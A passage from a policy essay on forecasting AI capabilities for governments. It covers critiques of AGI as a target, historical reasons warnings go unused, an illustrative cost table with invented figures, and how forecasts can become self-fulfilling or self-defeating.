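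A critic could also object that if the point of no return is invisible, "act now" is the right advice at every date, whatever the filings contain. Barnett answers that the recommendations are preparations with few downsides and don't amount to a halt. That is true of counting chips and talking to China, but less true of the proposal to discourage direct chip sales to small buyers and steer those buyers towards cloud services, which would give a few large companies even more control over computing power.

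Governments can also strengthen defences rather than rely on restraint alone. IFP argues that with better defences, AI could become more capable before slowing down became necessary. It also points out that restrictions on American models reduce risk only until Chinese developers catch up. The closing of Barnett's window matters less to a government that relies mainly on defence, but that government has an equally strong reason to want early warning, because defensive measures take a long time to put in place.

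### Is AGI too vague to forecast?

Many public forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most or all intellectual work. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reaching AGI would not be an event that policymakers could act on. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which had undeniably worked and had immediate effects. When OpenAI released its o3 model, some commentators called it AGI and others saw marginal improvement.

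They find a flaw in every kind of definition of AGI. A definition based on economic impact depends on conditions in the world, such as how firms and laws have adapted, so testers can't check it in a laboratory. Humanlike understanding is very hard to measure, and a model can meet a definition based on benchmarks but fail at ordinary jobs. They conclude that people will recognise AGI only in retrospect. Companies, however, have strong financial reasons to announce it early.

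Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* adds that the idea distracts policymakers from better-defined goals. It cites a poll in which 77 per cent of experts preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. The poll was about what researchers should build, so it has little bearing on whether officials should forecast what companies will build.

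Sarma and colleagues accept part of the criticism. AI's abilities are uneven, so a system that beats people in 80 per cent of fields could be near AGI or far from it, depending on what the other 20 per cent contains. But they think AGI remains a coherent idea if it means performing every task at expert level. More importantly, they want planners to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, just as defence planners work out what they would do in a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

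This is a good reply to anyone who thinks vague forecasts are useless, but it doesn't help much with timing. A health ministry can learn from a scenario that it should plan for AI-assisted bioweapons and still not know whether to build the laboratory this year or in five years. To decide that, officials need a dated forecast of something they can test. Toner (2026) recommends dropping "AGI" and naming the specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will improve itself at an explosive pace, but they still call early warning systems for that possibility important. Their objection is therefore to what the forecasts usually target, and a scheme that asked companies about fixed sets of network intrusions would avoid most of it.

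### Why warnings go unused

Leaders have failed to act on correct warnings of surprise attacks for several reasons. Acting can be expensive, and an earlier alarm may have led to nothing. Israel partly mobilised in the spring of 1973 for an attack that didn't come. That October its leaders hesitated, and ordered full mobilisation only on the morning that Egypt and Syria attacked. Leaders may also fear that a precaution will provoke the enemy, as Stalin did in 1941. A similar fear with AI is that slowing a domestic company will let a rival take the lead.

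Vague language can weaken a warning too. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, asked colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. A filing scheme that produced numbers would avoid this confusion if officials kept those numbers in what they sent to ministers.

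But even a clear forecast may not help a minister choose a response. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because the forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome. Suppose analysts see a 40 per cent chance that criminals will get a powerful hacking model within a year, and expect $10 billion of damage if they do. The table uses invented figures to compare three responses.

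| Response | Cost | Chance within a year | Damage if it happens | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 40% | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Repair hospital and utility networks | $0.5 billion | 40% | $6 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Delay releases by three months | $1 billion | 30% | $10 billion | $4 billion |

The repairs are the best choice even though they leave the forecast unchanged at 40 per cent. The delay lowers the probability but costs as much as it saves. A minister who saw only the first row would know that the danger was serious but not which response was better. Developers' filings contain almost nothing about the last three columns, so analysts need to work with the people who run networks and write budgets.

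Some officials may be waiting for firmer evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks and what reduces them tends to emerge slowly. It adds that some governments' reporting schemes are too new for anyone to know how useful they will be.

Other governments may believe the warning and still be unable to act alone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) attributes the continued acceleration of AI development, despite warnings from leading researchers, to a failure of coordination. If one company or country slows down, it bears the whole burden while its rivals continue. A better forecast could help only if the rivals shared it and each could check what the others were doing.

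Governments can also act on warnings without enough scrutiny. In 2023 hundreds of AI experts signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded as if the experts agreed, although they were deeply divided. The paper finds that policy leaders often defer to AI experts, including the heads of technology companies. A government with its own data and analysts would be better able to notice such disagreements.

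So far, governments seem to respond more to existing models than to forecasts. According to IFP, the US government restricted the deployment of Claude Mythos after Anthropic had developed it. Officials acted quickly then, but they had not secured the networks that Mythos threatened, despite years of published trends. To help officials decide faster next time, IFP wants CAISI to prepare guidelines with companies on what to do after a sudden jump in capabilities. It thinks the planning itself would be the main benefit, because officials and companies would have already worked out how to move staff and computing power to safety research and defence.

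### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the US semiconductor industry's association used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which let chipmakers, their suppliers and investors plan for the same dates. Everyone expected companies that fell behind the curve to lose to those that kept up. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

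AI forecasts could have the same effect. If a government announced that a capability was likely by 2028, investors might pay for more chips and rival states might start their own programmes, bringing the date forward. If compute and efficiency together grow fifteenfold a year, bringing a capability forward by three months takes almost twice as much training compute. One official forecast probably wouldn't raise spending by that much, especially when company leaders already make bolder predictions in public, though it might if it convinced a major government that it was losing a race.

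A published warning can also prevent what it predicts. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Few systems failed, and people still argue about whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. If an agency warned hospitals of AI attacks by June, and the hospitals repaired their networks and nothing happened, the agency could face the same argument.

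Forecasters can reduce the confusion by predicting capabilities and harms separately. Repairs in hospitals don't affect whether a model passes a fixed hacking test in a laboratory, so officials can still score the capability forecast fairly. For harm, the agency could publish one probability assuming the repairs go ahead and another assuming they don't. Officials could check only one of the two against events, but a minister would see before June how much the repairs were expected to reduce the chance of harm.
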